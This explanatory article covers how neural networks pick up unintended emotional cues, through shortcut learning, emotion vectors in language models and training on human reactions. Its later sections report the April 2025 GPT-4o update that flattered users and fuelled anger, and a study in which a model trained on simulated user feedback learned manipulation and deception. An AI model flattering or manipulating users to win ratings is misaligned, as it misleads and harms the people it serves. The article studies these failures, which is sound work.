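# Unintended emotional cues in deep-learning models: why models learn them and how to detect them

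## What is an unintended emotional cue?

An unintended emotional cue is an emotional property of the input, such as the anger in a letter, the expression on a face, or the worry in a voice, that a model encodes or uses although its developers did not mean it to. This can happen because a neural network learns a task from examples and can come to rely on any regularity in them that helps with the task.

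In 1904, a horse in Berlin called Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. He also seemed to read, know the calendar and tell musical notes apart. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, believed that Hans could think. Fraud seemed unlikely, since Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, and in September a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, found no tricks.

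The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, his book of 1907, describes what happened when he varied what the questioner knew and what the horse could see. He held up cards with numerals on them. When the questioner knew the number, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 tests; when nobody present knew it, he managed 8% of 49. Sums went the same way. Von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total, and Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the experimenters knew the total, he got 29 of 31. Then came large blinders. Hans answered 2 of 35 questions correctly when he could not see the questioner, and 89% of 56 when he could. (In another 11 tests nobody could be sure what he had seen.)

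Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, people bent forward very slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, their heads jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. He asked for 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20 times.

Pfungst traced the jerk to an emotional source by observing himself while he questioned Hans. Thinking of the number was not enough. He had to be tense with expectation ("a strong affective element must enter in"), and his head moved when the tension broke. Once, when he wanted 10 taps but concentrated only weakly, Hans gave 13 and then 12; when he concentrated harder, Hans gave 8. This evidence rests on introspection, so it is weaker than the evidence from the card tests. But if Pfungst was right, Hans had learned to read an outward sign of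 human feeling that people did not know they were giving.

Machine-learning researchers use the term "Clever Hans effect", after the horse. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech recordings, describes the effect as strong performance that comes from unintended or irrelevant features that happen to correlate with the right answers in the data.

### A classifier for customer complaints

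Suppose a company receives thousands of complaints a day and wants to deal with the urgent ones first. It trains a neural network on several years of old complaints, each marked by staff at the time as urgent or not. That mark is the training target, the answer the network should learn to produce.

A neural network is a program that turns an input into numbers and passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic to produce an output, in this case an urgency score. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by other numbers, called weights, and combines the results. The weights start out roughly random. Training compares the network's score for each old complaint with the mark from the staff, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The network learns to score complaints through many such steps, without anyone writing a rule for what makes a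 complaint urgent. The company then freezes the weights and feeds in new complaints. The numbers the layers compute along the way are called activations, which Stanford's Luo Lab describes, for language models, as the intermediate numbers from which the model computes its output text. Activations change from one complaint to the next, while the weights stay the same.

The company wants the score to depend on the fault that the customer describes. Suppose one customer politely mentions that her new heater smells of gas and asks whether somebody could look at it when convenient. Another writes in capitals, with three exclamation marks, that the company has misspelled his name again. If staff mostly marked angry letters as urgent in the past, the network can reduce its error by scoring angry letters higher, and it may rank the misspelled name above the smell of gas.

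A cue is any property of the input that helps a model predict its training target. The smell of gas and the capitals are both cues. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the target in the training data but fails where that correlation does not hold. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the example of a network that classifies cows well on grass but fails when they are elsewhere. (The paper calls the grass a "shortcut feature" and uses "shortcut" only for the decision rule that relies on it.) It also describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Position predicted the label as well as shape did in the training pictures, so the network could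 not have learned from them that shape was the intended cue.

Psychologists use the term affect for what the angry letter conveys. It is broader than emotion and includes moods and tone. *There is no happiness in positive affect*, a paper on models of affect, applies the term to every state that has a pleasant or unpleasant quality. That quality is called valence. The other common dimension is arousal, which is roughly how intense or activated the state is. Both come from a model that the psychologist James Russell published in 1980. Fury and gloom are both unpleasant, but fury is high in arousal and gloom is low. The difference could matter a good deal for the complaint classifier. If the network responds only to arousal, a customer who writes in quiet despair gets no more attention than a contented one.

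### Encoded, used, intended

The question of whether the classifier "picks up on anger" combines three others: is information about anger encoded, is it used, and is it intended? Information is encoded if one can read it from a model's internals, for example by predicting from the activations alone whether a letter was angry. It is used if changing it changes the output. It is intended if the developers meant the model to carry it or act on it.

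A network that uses tone must also encode it, because a change in tone can affect the output only by first changing the activations. But a network can also encode information that has no effect on its answer. Whether a cue is intended depends on what people want from the network, not on the network itself, and Geirhos and colleagues remark that people can differ on which solution is the intended one. If the company decided that furious customers should come first because they are the most likely to leave, the same model, with the same weights and scores, would be doing what the company wants. An unintended cue is therefore not necessarily harmful, or even a shortcut. If anger accompanied serious faults everywhere, the classifier would be relying on an unintended cue that was always reliable.

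Real systems can have some of these properties without the others. In a program built to recognise emotion from the voice, the emotional information is encoded, used and intended. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) notes that such programs reach high accuracy from sound alone, but reports that general-purpose language models that accept audio were much less accurate. The models were asked to name the speaker's emotion in recordings where actors spoke neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in an angry, sad or happy voice. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading Google model, was right 34.9% of the time, against 12.5% for blind guessing. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a smaller open model, scored 34.0% from the recording alone and only 19.8% when it also received the neutral transcript. Since the voice was the same both times, the model presumably still encoded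 some of the emotion in it and the words overrode it, though a test of answers alone cannot confirm this.

A developer can also train a model to recognise emotion and get one that detects something else. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) created this problem deliberately by adding a cough to every clip labelled "happy" in a collection of emotional speech, then training an emotion recogniser on the result. The recogniser's score for detecting happiness, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.761 without the coughs to 0.943 with them. Anyone who looked only at the score would have thought the recogniser had become better at detecting happiness.

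Face recognition is the opposite case, because a network can learn emotional information that nobody intended and that the task hardly needs. In *Learning Emotional-Blinded Face Representations*, Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2020) started with a network trained to identify people from about 3 million photographs. Such a network turns each face into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the whole input. It should recognise people whatever their expression, yet a classifier given only the embeddings could learn to tell expressions apart. When Peña and colleagues retrained the system to remove this information, it became only slightly worse at recognising people. That suggests the original network encoded expression without depending on it much. The retrained system is an approximate example of the remaining possibility, a network in which emotional information is neither intended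 nor, for the most part, present.

Developers are most concerned about information that a model uses but nobody meant it to use. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models decide whether patients could look after themselves at home, should see a clinician in person, or needed a test or referral. They also rewrote patients' descriptions in a more expressive or colloquial tone while trying to keep the medical content the same. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, matched the physicians' majority judgement 91.7% of the time on the original texts. Its agreement fell by about 10 percentage points on the expressive versions, and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by almost 16.

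Because rewriting a message could also change the medical picture, Gourabathina and colleagues looked separately at cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same after the rewrite. Averaged over changes of tone and of the patient's gender, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0, while the physicians' accuracy barely changed. As the researchers acknowledge, this does not prove that the two versions were medically equivalent. Colloquial language is also not the same as emotional language. Still, it is hard to believe that the developers wanted a patient's manner of writing to affect the decision this much. They may well have wanted it to affect the wording of the reply, so whether a cue is intended depends on the output.

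### Whose emotion is it?

In the triage study, the emotion belongs to the person whose message the model is answering, while in the face network it belongs to someone in the material the model processes. The two are easy to confuse when the material is text. For example, an employee at the company might calmly paste a furious complaint into a chatbot and ask for a summary. If the chatbot tries to soothe the employee, it has attributed the anger to the wrong person.

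A chatbot also involves the character it plays. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of human writing. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) points out that an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, so information about emotion helps with this prediction. The developers then train the model to play a helpful assistant, and what it learned about people in general carries over to that role.

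The research behind Anthropic's article gives some idea of how a model distinguishes between the speakers' emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) searched the activations of the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model for emotion vectors, directions that each represent one emotion concept, such as "calm" or "afraid". They found one set of directions for the emotion of whoever is currently speaking and another, almost unrelated set for the other speaker. Neither set was specific to the user or the assistant, and the researchers found much the same directions when they gave the speakers generic names. Strengthening some of these vectors changed the model's behavior, which shows that the model uses them, although it could have learned them without anyone training it to.

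An emotion vector can also be active when neither speaker expresses the emotion. In one test by Sofroniew and colleagues, a user reports feeling great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector tracked the danger of the situation, becoming more active, starting with the user's own cheerful words, when the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams.

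This does not mean that the model was afraid, because encoding the concept of an emotion is different from having the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues say explicitly that their results do not imply any subjective experience. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophy paper, adds that the fear a model represents may belong to a person in a story, the user, or the persona in the conversation.

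Finally, the emotion may be in the people whose reactions supplied the training target, rather than in the input. Perhaps the company's staff marked some complaints as urgent because angry letters rattled them. Their reaction is then part of the target, much as the tension that guided Hans was the questioner's and had nothing to do with the sum. A network that learns to reproduce the staff's marks will also learn to reproduce that reaction, and it will look accurate when the company checks its scores against more marks from the same staff.

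## Why does a network learn emotional signals that nobody asked for?

Nobody at the complaints company told the network to look at tone. It may do so anyway because tone predicts the marks that the staff gave, and all the more if tone is easier to extract from a letter than the fault is. If the company built its classifier on top of a language model, the network probably also learned a good deal about emotion before it saw a single complaint, when its only task was to predict text. (Training on people's ratings and clicks adds a further reason.)

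### How much weight a cue earns

Suppose the network reduces each letter to one cue, tone, which is +1 if the letter is angry and −1 if it is calm. It multiplies tone by a weight w to get an urgency score, and a positive score means "urgent". Staff marked half of the old letters as urgent, and tone matches their mark with probability p.

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, also called cross-entropy, which for one letter is ln(1 + e^(−m)). Here m is the margin: the score itself if the letter was urgent, and minus the score if it was not. A confident right answer has a large positive margin and costs almost nothing, while a confident wrong answer has a large negative margin and costs a lot. Tone gives a margin of w on a share p of the letters and −w on the rest, so the average loss is

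p ln(1 + e^(−w)) + (1 − p) ln(1 + e^w).

This is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when (1 − p)e^w = p. The best weight is therefore

w = ln(p/(1 − p)),

the logarithm of the odds that the cue is right. A cue that is right half of the time gets a weight of zero, and the weight grows without limit as p approaches 1. With two cues, each keeps the weight it would have alone, provided that they are independent among letters with the same mark. (Among the urgent letters, for instance, the angry ones must be no more likely than the calm ones to describe a serious fault.) Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds from the two cues, so the logarithms add.

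If tone matches the mark 95% of the time and the letter's content matches it 90% of the time, perhaps because customers often describe faults badly, the weights are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for tone and ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 for content.

| Letter | Score | Probability of "urgent" |
|---|---|---|
| Angry, serious fault | 2.94 + 2.20 = 5.14 | 99.4% |
| Angry, trivial fault | 2.94 − 2.20 = 0.75 | 68% |
| Calm, serious fault | −2.94 + 2.20 = −0.75 | 32% |
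| Calm, trivial fault | −2.94 − 2.20 = −5.14 | 0.6% |

The middle scores are 0.75 rather than 0.74 because of rounding. When tone and content disagree, the classifier always follows tone. They disagree in 14% of the old letters, and tone is right in about two thirds of those, so following tone is the correct choice on this data. The classifier makes the same decisions as it would using tone alone, and its accuracy is 95%.

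Then customers discover that angry letters get faster answers, and soon tone predicts no better than a coin toss. The classifier is right 90% of the time in the half of the letters where tone agrees with content, but only 10% of the time in the other half, because it follows tone when the two conflict. Its overall accuracy falls to 50%, although content alone would still give 90%. The fit was statistically sound, since anyone who fitted the two weights by hand would have got the same result.

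If the figures were reversed, with content at 95% and tone at 90%, tone would never decide a case, but it would still change the score. A calm letter about a gas leak would score 0.75 and an angry one 5.14, which matters if the company answers letters in order of score.

Real data contain many such cues. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from some hospitals but surprisingly badly in scans from others. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and used the pneumonia rate there to make its predictions.

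### Why the easier cue gets ahead

A real network has to compute tone and content from the text, rather than receiving them as two numbers. Tone is probably easier to compute, because capitals, exclamation marks and insults may run through a whole letter, while a mention of the smell of gas takes up only a few words.

A head start matters because the logistic loss flattens as the margin grows. Training shifts the weights in proportion to the slope of the loss, which has size 1/(1 + e^m) at margin m. This is 0.5 at a margin of 0, before the network has learned anything, and about 0.047 at a margin of 3. Once the network reaches a margin of 3 on a letter by using its tone, that letter has less than a tenth of its original influence on the weights, even if it also describes a fault clearly.

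In the complaint example, the average pull on the content weight falls from 0.40 at the start of training to about 0.08 once the tone weight reaches 2.94. Half of the remaining pull comes from the 5% of letters in which tone is misleading. If tone were right 99% of the time, the pull would drop to 0.016. With enough training, a model with only two weights would still reach a content weight of 2.20, because it has a single best solution. But a deep network has to learn how to detect serious faults from scratch, and the developers may stop training before the weak pull has produced a detector.

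Geirhos and colleagues noted in 2020 that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. They also mentioned a similar effect called blocking, in which an animal that already associates a flash of light with food sometimes fails to learn a second signal that predicts the food equally well.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Gradient Starvation* (2020) with two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When a slight shift of the points opened a narrow gap between the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Its loss was close to zero, and neither longer training nor the standard remedies the researchers tried made it use the vertical one. They also proved that strengthening the dominant feature reduces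 the trained network's response to the weaker one, though only for two interacting features in very wide networks that behave almost linearly. The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which applied it to frequent features that slow the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that starvation can be useful when the dominant cue is reliable, because it keeps the network from fitting chance patterns in the data.

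Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity, how often it matches the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. They generated artificial data with two cues and controlled both properties. In one setting, one cue matched the label 90% of the time and the other 85%, but the less reliable cue was 64 times as strong in the input. The networks relied on the less reliable cue more than a statistically optimal classifier would. Networks that only multiply and add showed little of this bias. A single layer with a nonlinear step was enough to produce it, and more layers strengthened it.

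In one experiment, Hermann and colleagues trained an image network to predict whether photographs of celebrities were labeled "Attractive", and varied how often smiling went with that label. As the association grew stronger, the network became much more accurate on photographs where smile and label agreed and much less accurate on those where they didn't. An optimal classifier's accuracy would have changed far less. The network therefore gave smiling more weight than its predictive value justified, which the arithmetic in the complaint example doesn't explain.

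Hermann and colleagues conclude that smiling is the more available cue because predictivity does not explain the result. This reasoning is a little circular, since they had no separate measure of how available a smile is in photographs. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), which adopts their definitions, acknowledges that availability is much harder to define mathematically than predictivity. So anger is plausibly more available than the description of a fault, but these experiments did not test this.

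In more recent theoretical work, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a two-layer network trained on examples whose label depends on whether exactly one of two properties is present. (A smoke alarm, for example, is faulty if it sounds without smoke or stays silent in smoke, so you can't tell whether it is faulty just from whether it sounds.) A third, simpler property usually predicts the label too. They proved that the network learns this simple property first, and exponentially fast, and that the resulting large margins then suppress learning of the relation between the other two. If examples where the simple property predicts the wrong label are rare enough, the network ends up getting almost all of them wrong, even with enough data to have learned the relation had the simple property been absent.

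"Rare enough" here means a share that shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer, so the proof does not cover a fixed 5%. LaBonte and Muthukumar study fixed shares with simulations and a simplified calculation for one neuron. In the calculation, the margin from the simple cue settles at ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the share of exceptions. With 5% exceptions this is 2.94 again. The harder cue then grows slowly until it overtakes the simple one, and by their formula it grows about a third as fast with 1% exceptions as with 5%. In simulations with enough exceptions, the network eventually learned the harder cue but also kept the simple one, in separate neurons. This suggests that the complaints company should collect calm letters about serious faults and furious letters about minor ones, because collecting more of the usual mix would not change the share of exceptions.

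Researchers still disagree about how far such results generalise. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) concludes that training on small random batches of data favours the intended cue, and that only training on all the data at once favours shortcuts. LaBonte and Muthukumar, however, proved their result for small batches. The two analyses start from different assumptions (the first assumes that the network contains specialised subnetworks for different cues), so they do not strictly contradict each other, but they would lead a developer to expect different outcomes. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares two training algorithms on handwritten digits with a telltale pixel. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent did better than the newer Muon when the pixel was faint and worse when it was bright, apparently because stochastic gradient descent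 concentrates on the dominant cue. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that shortcuts can dominate a network's decisions even when training keeps the margins under control, so shrinking gradients are probably not the whole explanation.

The amount of training data also affects which rule a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which the best rule needs the fewest bits in total to describe it and to correct its predictions on the training examples. A simple rule takes fewer bits to describe but more to correct, so it has the lower total only when the dataset is small. Suppose a rule for recognising serious faults matches 95% of the marks, and a simpler rule for recognising anger matches 90%. The fault rule then saves about 0.18 bits of correction per letter. If it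 takes 10,000 more bits to describe, it has the lower total after about 55,000 letters.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits. When they added an unreliable colour cue, networks relied on it while data were scarce and switched to the digit's shape when there were more. When they added small watermarks, which predicted the label well but took a lot of memorising, networks used the shape first and the watermarks later. The dataset sizes at which networks switched correlated at 0.976 with those the theory predicted. More data can therefore remove a dependence on capitals and later create one on something subtler, such as sarcasm. Where tone is both the simpler and the more predictive cue, as in the table above, the theory gives no reason to expect that more letters of the same kind would help.

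### Emotion helps to predict text

Information about the writer's mood helps a language model predict the next piece of text. Suppose that happy reviewers write "love" rather than "hate" nine times out of ten, unhappy reviewers do the reverse, and the two groups are equally large. A model that ignores mood needs 1 bit on average to encode the choice between the two words, while one that has inferred the mood from the preceding sentences needs about 0.47 bits. This reduction recurs at every word that depends on mood, so training rewards the model for tracking mood.

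*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes an early case. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels, to predict the next byte (roughly one character) of text. The network stored information about the preceding text in 4,096 internal units. Radford and colleagues then fitted a simple classifier to these units, using reviews that people had labelled as positive or negative, and found that it relied almost entirely on one unit. A single threshold on that unit classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together.

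The network also used what became known as the "sentiment neuron" when writing reviews. When Radford and colleagues held the neuron at a positive value, the network produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at a negative value it produced complaints. The control was imperfect, since some negative reviews also contained praise.

Radford and colleagues wanted a model that represented sentiment and chose product reviews for that reason, so its appearance was not a complete surprise. They thought it unrealistic to expect a model trained on novels to capture the exact sentiment of a review. They called it an open question why the network stored sentiment so neatly in one unit, though they suspected the reason was that sentiment is very useful for predicting reviews.

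Five years later, the evidence for general language models looked much less clear. In *Representing affect information in word embeddings*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) concluded that BERT, a widely used Google model, did not saliently encode the affect of English words unless it had extra training on emotional text or saw the words in emotional contexts. They gave BERT 5,586 words one at a time and found the principal components of the embeddings, the directions along which the words differed most. Neither of the first two components had a correlation above 0.13 with human ratings of valence. When the same words came from film reviews, the highest correlation was 0.29.

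In the same study, however, a simple classifier that received only BERT's embedding of a single word told pleasant words from unpleasant ones with 76% accuracy, and with 93% accuracy on a sample of strongly emotional words. BERT had therefore encoded valence, but not along the directions that accounted for most of the variation among words. This is not surprising for a general vocabulary, in which words also differ in topic and grammar.

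Models have grown much larger since then, but researchers have also changed how they look for emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues derived the emotion vectors they found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from whole stories about 171 emotions, and the main direction among these vectors correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.81. Differences between emotions stand out more when every input is about an emotion, so a comparison with the 2022 figures cannot show how much of the change comes from better models.

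Claude's developers might also have taught it about emotion when they trained it as an assistant and shaped its character. Two replications in models with downloadable weights are evidence against this being the main source. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) examined two small chat models. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) examined the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained as an assistant. For each emotion, Hollowell averaged the model's activations over 1,200 stories, subtracted the average for all emotions, and removed directions along which activations also varied in neutral dialogues. The table gives the correlations between the two main directions and human ratings.

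| Model | Valence | Arousal | Choice of layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 | About two thirds of the way through |
| Apertus-8B (chat) | 0.76 | 0.45 | Best layer and story set for each figure |
| Gemma-4-E4B (chat) | 0.83 | 0.41 | Best layer and story set for each figure |
| Gemma 2 27B (base) | 0.72 | 0.67 | Two thirds of the way through, fixed in advance |

The figures for the two small models are inflated because they are the best of many. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that valence emerged abruptly in the second half of Apertus, whereas in Gemma-4-E4B it was strongest in the early layers and then faded from the main direction. Hollowell's 0.72 is lower but harder to dismiss, because he followed the original study's procedure wherever it was published and did not adjust it to make the models agree. His result for the base model shows that training on prediction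 alone can produce a clear valence direction.

The evidence on arousal is weaker. In the two chat models, the correlation was at most 0.21 with stories written by Apertus but above 0.4 with stories written by Gemma, so it depended heavily on the stories used. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.67, which is comparable to Claude's, but he does not count it as a replication because it appeared only in late layers and only when all 171 emotions were included.

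Language itself may partly explain why models learn valence. As Hollowell recounts, psychologists in the 1950s found that good versus bad was the leading dimension in how people judge the meaning of words, and a 2016 study found valence among the main directions of much simpler word embeddings. In Gemma, the fixed numbers that represent each word fragment before the model processes any context gave a correlation of 0.48 with valence but only 0.18 with arousal. Models therefore seem to need context to detect how agitated somebody is.

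Neither replication tested whether these directions affect what the models write, so they show only that the models encode the information. The stories were also written by language models, so strictly speaking, Hollowell measured how Gemma represents emotion as Claude writes about it.

The evidence for images is thinner. Gupta and Gupta (2020), in *Investigating Emotion-Color Association in Deep Neural Networks*, asked 56 people which of five colours suited the feeling of each of 50 grey photographs. They then measured how similar the photographs and colours were inside networks that had only learned to classify objects. The correlation between these similarities and the human choices was at most 0.33, or 0.63 after the researchers fitted an extra transformation to those choices. The correlation almost vanished when they shuffled the colours, so it was probably not due to chance. But a link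 between a photograph and a colour is a very indirect sign of emotion.

Du, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, had two larger models make millions of judgements about which of three emotional videos was the odd one out. One model watched the videos and the other read descriptions of them. Their judgements grouped the videos largely by human emotion categories, although the researchers gave the models no category labels for the task. The models' answers therefore reflect emotional distinctions, but this result doesn't show where inside the models those distinctions arise.

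### Shortcuts and by-products

In the complaint classifier, tone is a shortcut that displaces the intended cue, which is the fault the customer describes. When the two conflict, the fault does not affect the decision. The sentiment neuron was a by-product of learning to predict reviews, and it did not displace what the network had learned about products and grammar. The face network that Peña and colleagues studied seems to have encoded facial expression in much the same way.

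A network can learn one cue even when its answers depend on another. In a well-known experiment from 2020, researchers joined pictures of handwritten digits to pictures of cars and trucks, so that either half of the image was enough to give the right answer. The trained networks' answers depended entirely on the digits, and replacing the vehicles made no difference. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits this task and reports that networks do learn to detect the vehicles, as the strongest components of what they have learned show. If the same is true of a company's tone-driven classifier, the network might already have a usable detector for serious faults, and the company would mainly need to change how much weight that detector gets.

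By-products can also become shortcuts. A company today would probably build its complaint classifier from a language model that already represents valence along a prominent direction, training it further on a few thousand marked letters instead of starting from random weights. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex rules easier to learn later, because the model has already learned much of the structure they need. They have useful rules in mind, but the same reasoning applies to anger. If the language model already separates furious letters from calm ones, the classifier only needs to put a weight on that difference, and it may do so long before it has learned which faults are dangerous. None of the studies above tested this step directly. If this is right, deleting the emotional information from the language model would have a serious drawback, because a model that answers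 complaints as well as sorting them needs that information to respond to angry customers.

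## How does training on human reactions teach a model to respond to feelings?

The complaint classifier learned from marks that staff had put on other people's letters. Many systems learn instead from how people react to their output, such as which of two answers a rater prefers, whether a user presses the thumbs-up button, or how long someone spends on a post. These reactions depend partly on how good the output was and partly on how it made the person feel. The training signal mixes the two, so a model can raise its score by improving either.

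### From a reaction to a reward

Developers can't write down a formula for a good answer, so they ask people. A rater reads a message with two possible answers and picks the better one. From many such choices the developers train a reward model, a second network that reads a message and an answer and produces a score, called the reward, which should be higher for answers that people prefer. Under the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

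1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. Fitting it uses the same logistic loss as the complaint classifier, so whatever raters tend to favour earns a weight, just as tone did there.

Developers then use the reward for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, the developers rate them with a mixture of reward signals, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely.

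Suppose an angry customer asks a chatbot about a late delivery, and the model is equally likely to give either of two answers. Both contain the same correct information, but one also takes the customer's side against the courier. If raters choose that answer 60% of the time, its reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Developers usually add a penalty for straying from the original model. The optimal policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 1, the model takes the customer's side 60% of the time, as often as the raters preferred it. With β = 0.1, the odds grow 58-fold and it does so 98% of the time. Real training may stop short of this optimum, but it can still turn a slight preference among raters into something the model does almost every time.

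Now suppose raters lean the other way when the customer is calm, and choose the neutral answer 60% of the time. If half of the customers are angry, a model gains nothing by favouring one answer regardless of mood, but it can earn the higher reward in both groups by matching its answer to the customer's mood. With β = 0.1, it would side with 98% of angry customers and 2% of calm ones. A language model probably already represents the customer's anger as a by-product of learning to predict text, so training only has to connect that information to the answer.

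Some of this is what developers want, since an upset customer may well deserve a different reply. But the reward is a single number, which doesn't show whether the raters found the partisan answer more helpful or only more gratifying.

Social media companies can get their signal without asking anyone. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, explain that the core of a feed's ranking formula is typically a weighted sum of predicted reactions:

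score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(reply) + …

A model learns the probabilities from users' past behaviour, and the company chooses the weights. The full formula often has hundreds more terms. This method needs no reinforcement learning, and the ranker only selects among posts people have written, whereas training a chatbot changes what the chatbot writes. But the ranker also favours posts that provoke the reactions it counts.

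The weights given to predicted reactions can change which post ranks higher. X, formerly Twitter, has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, according to Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. If a like counts 1 and a reply 27, a pleasant post with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply would score 0.15, while an infuriating post with chances of 3% and 1% would score 0.30. The infuriating post ranks higher even though the formula has no term for anger.

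### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, none of which the company had intended.

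The update combined several changes, including some involving memory, fresher data and user feedback. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI doesn't say how it turned these ratings into a score, though the obvious way would be to use a reward model that predicts them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably made the model still more sycophantic, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

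Adding a second training signal can push a model towards flattery even when the first signal has no fault. In an invented example, the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the total weight, the frank answer wins by 0.8 to 0.4. At 60%, it loses by 0.6 to 0.8, so training favours flattery even though the primary signal's scores haven't changed.

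Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual checks:

| Check | What it involved | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of test questions on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results, but no launch test tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test | A small number of users tried the new model, and OpenAI compared their feedback and usage | They seemed to like it |
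| Expert testers | Staff who talked with the model at length | Some said that it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style |

The A/B test was a weak check on this problem because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which was also part of the reward. If users press thumbs-up for flattery, they will do so in the test too, and the flattery will make the model look better.

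The expert testers had no such conflict, but OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy. Its numbers were good, and the testers' impressions were its only reason for doubt. OpenAI launched the model and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April and spent the weekend monitoring it. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. It then announced that it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional early trial phase for some launches.

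A shorter statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Social media companies already had evidence that short-term and long-term results can conflict. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that removed some of the quality terms, such as penalties for clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. Experiments that inform a launch typically run for one or two weeks, so such a test would probably have favoured the change.

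The episode is suggestive but incomplete evidence about emotional cues. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither statement includes a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, or a test that varied the user's mood while keeping the request the same. A model that "fuels anger" may have detected the anger and matched it, or it may agree with everyone, including angry people.

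### Simulated users who could be won over

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) deliberately set up this kind of training to see what a model would learn. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. It held conversations with simulated users, most of them played by another copy of the same model, who gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns directly from such ratings and needs no separate reward model.

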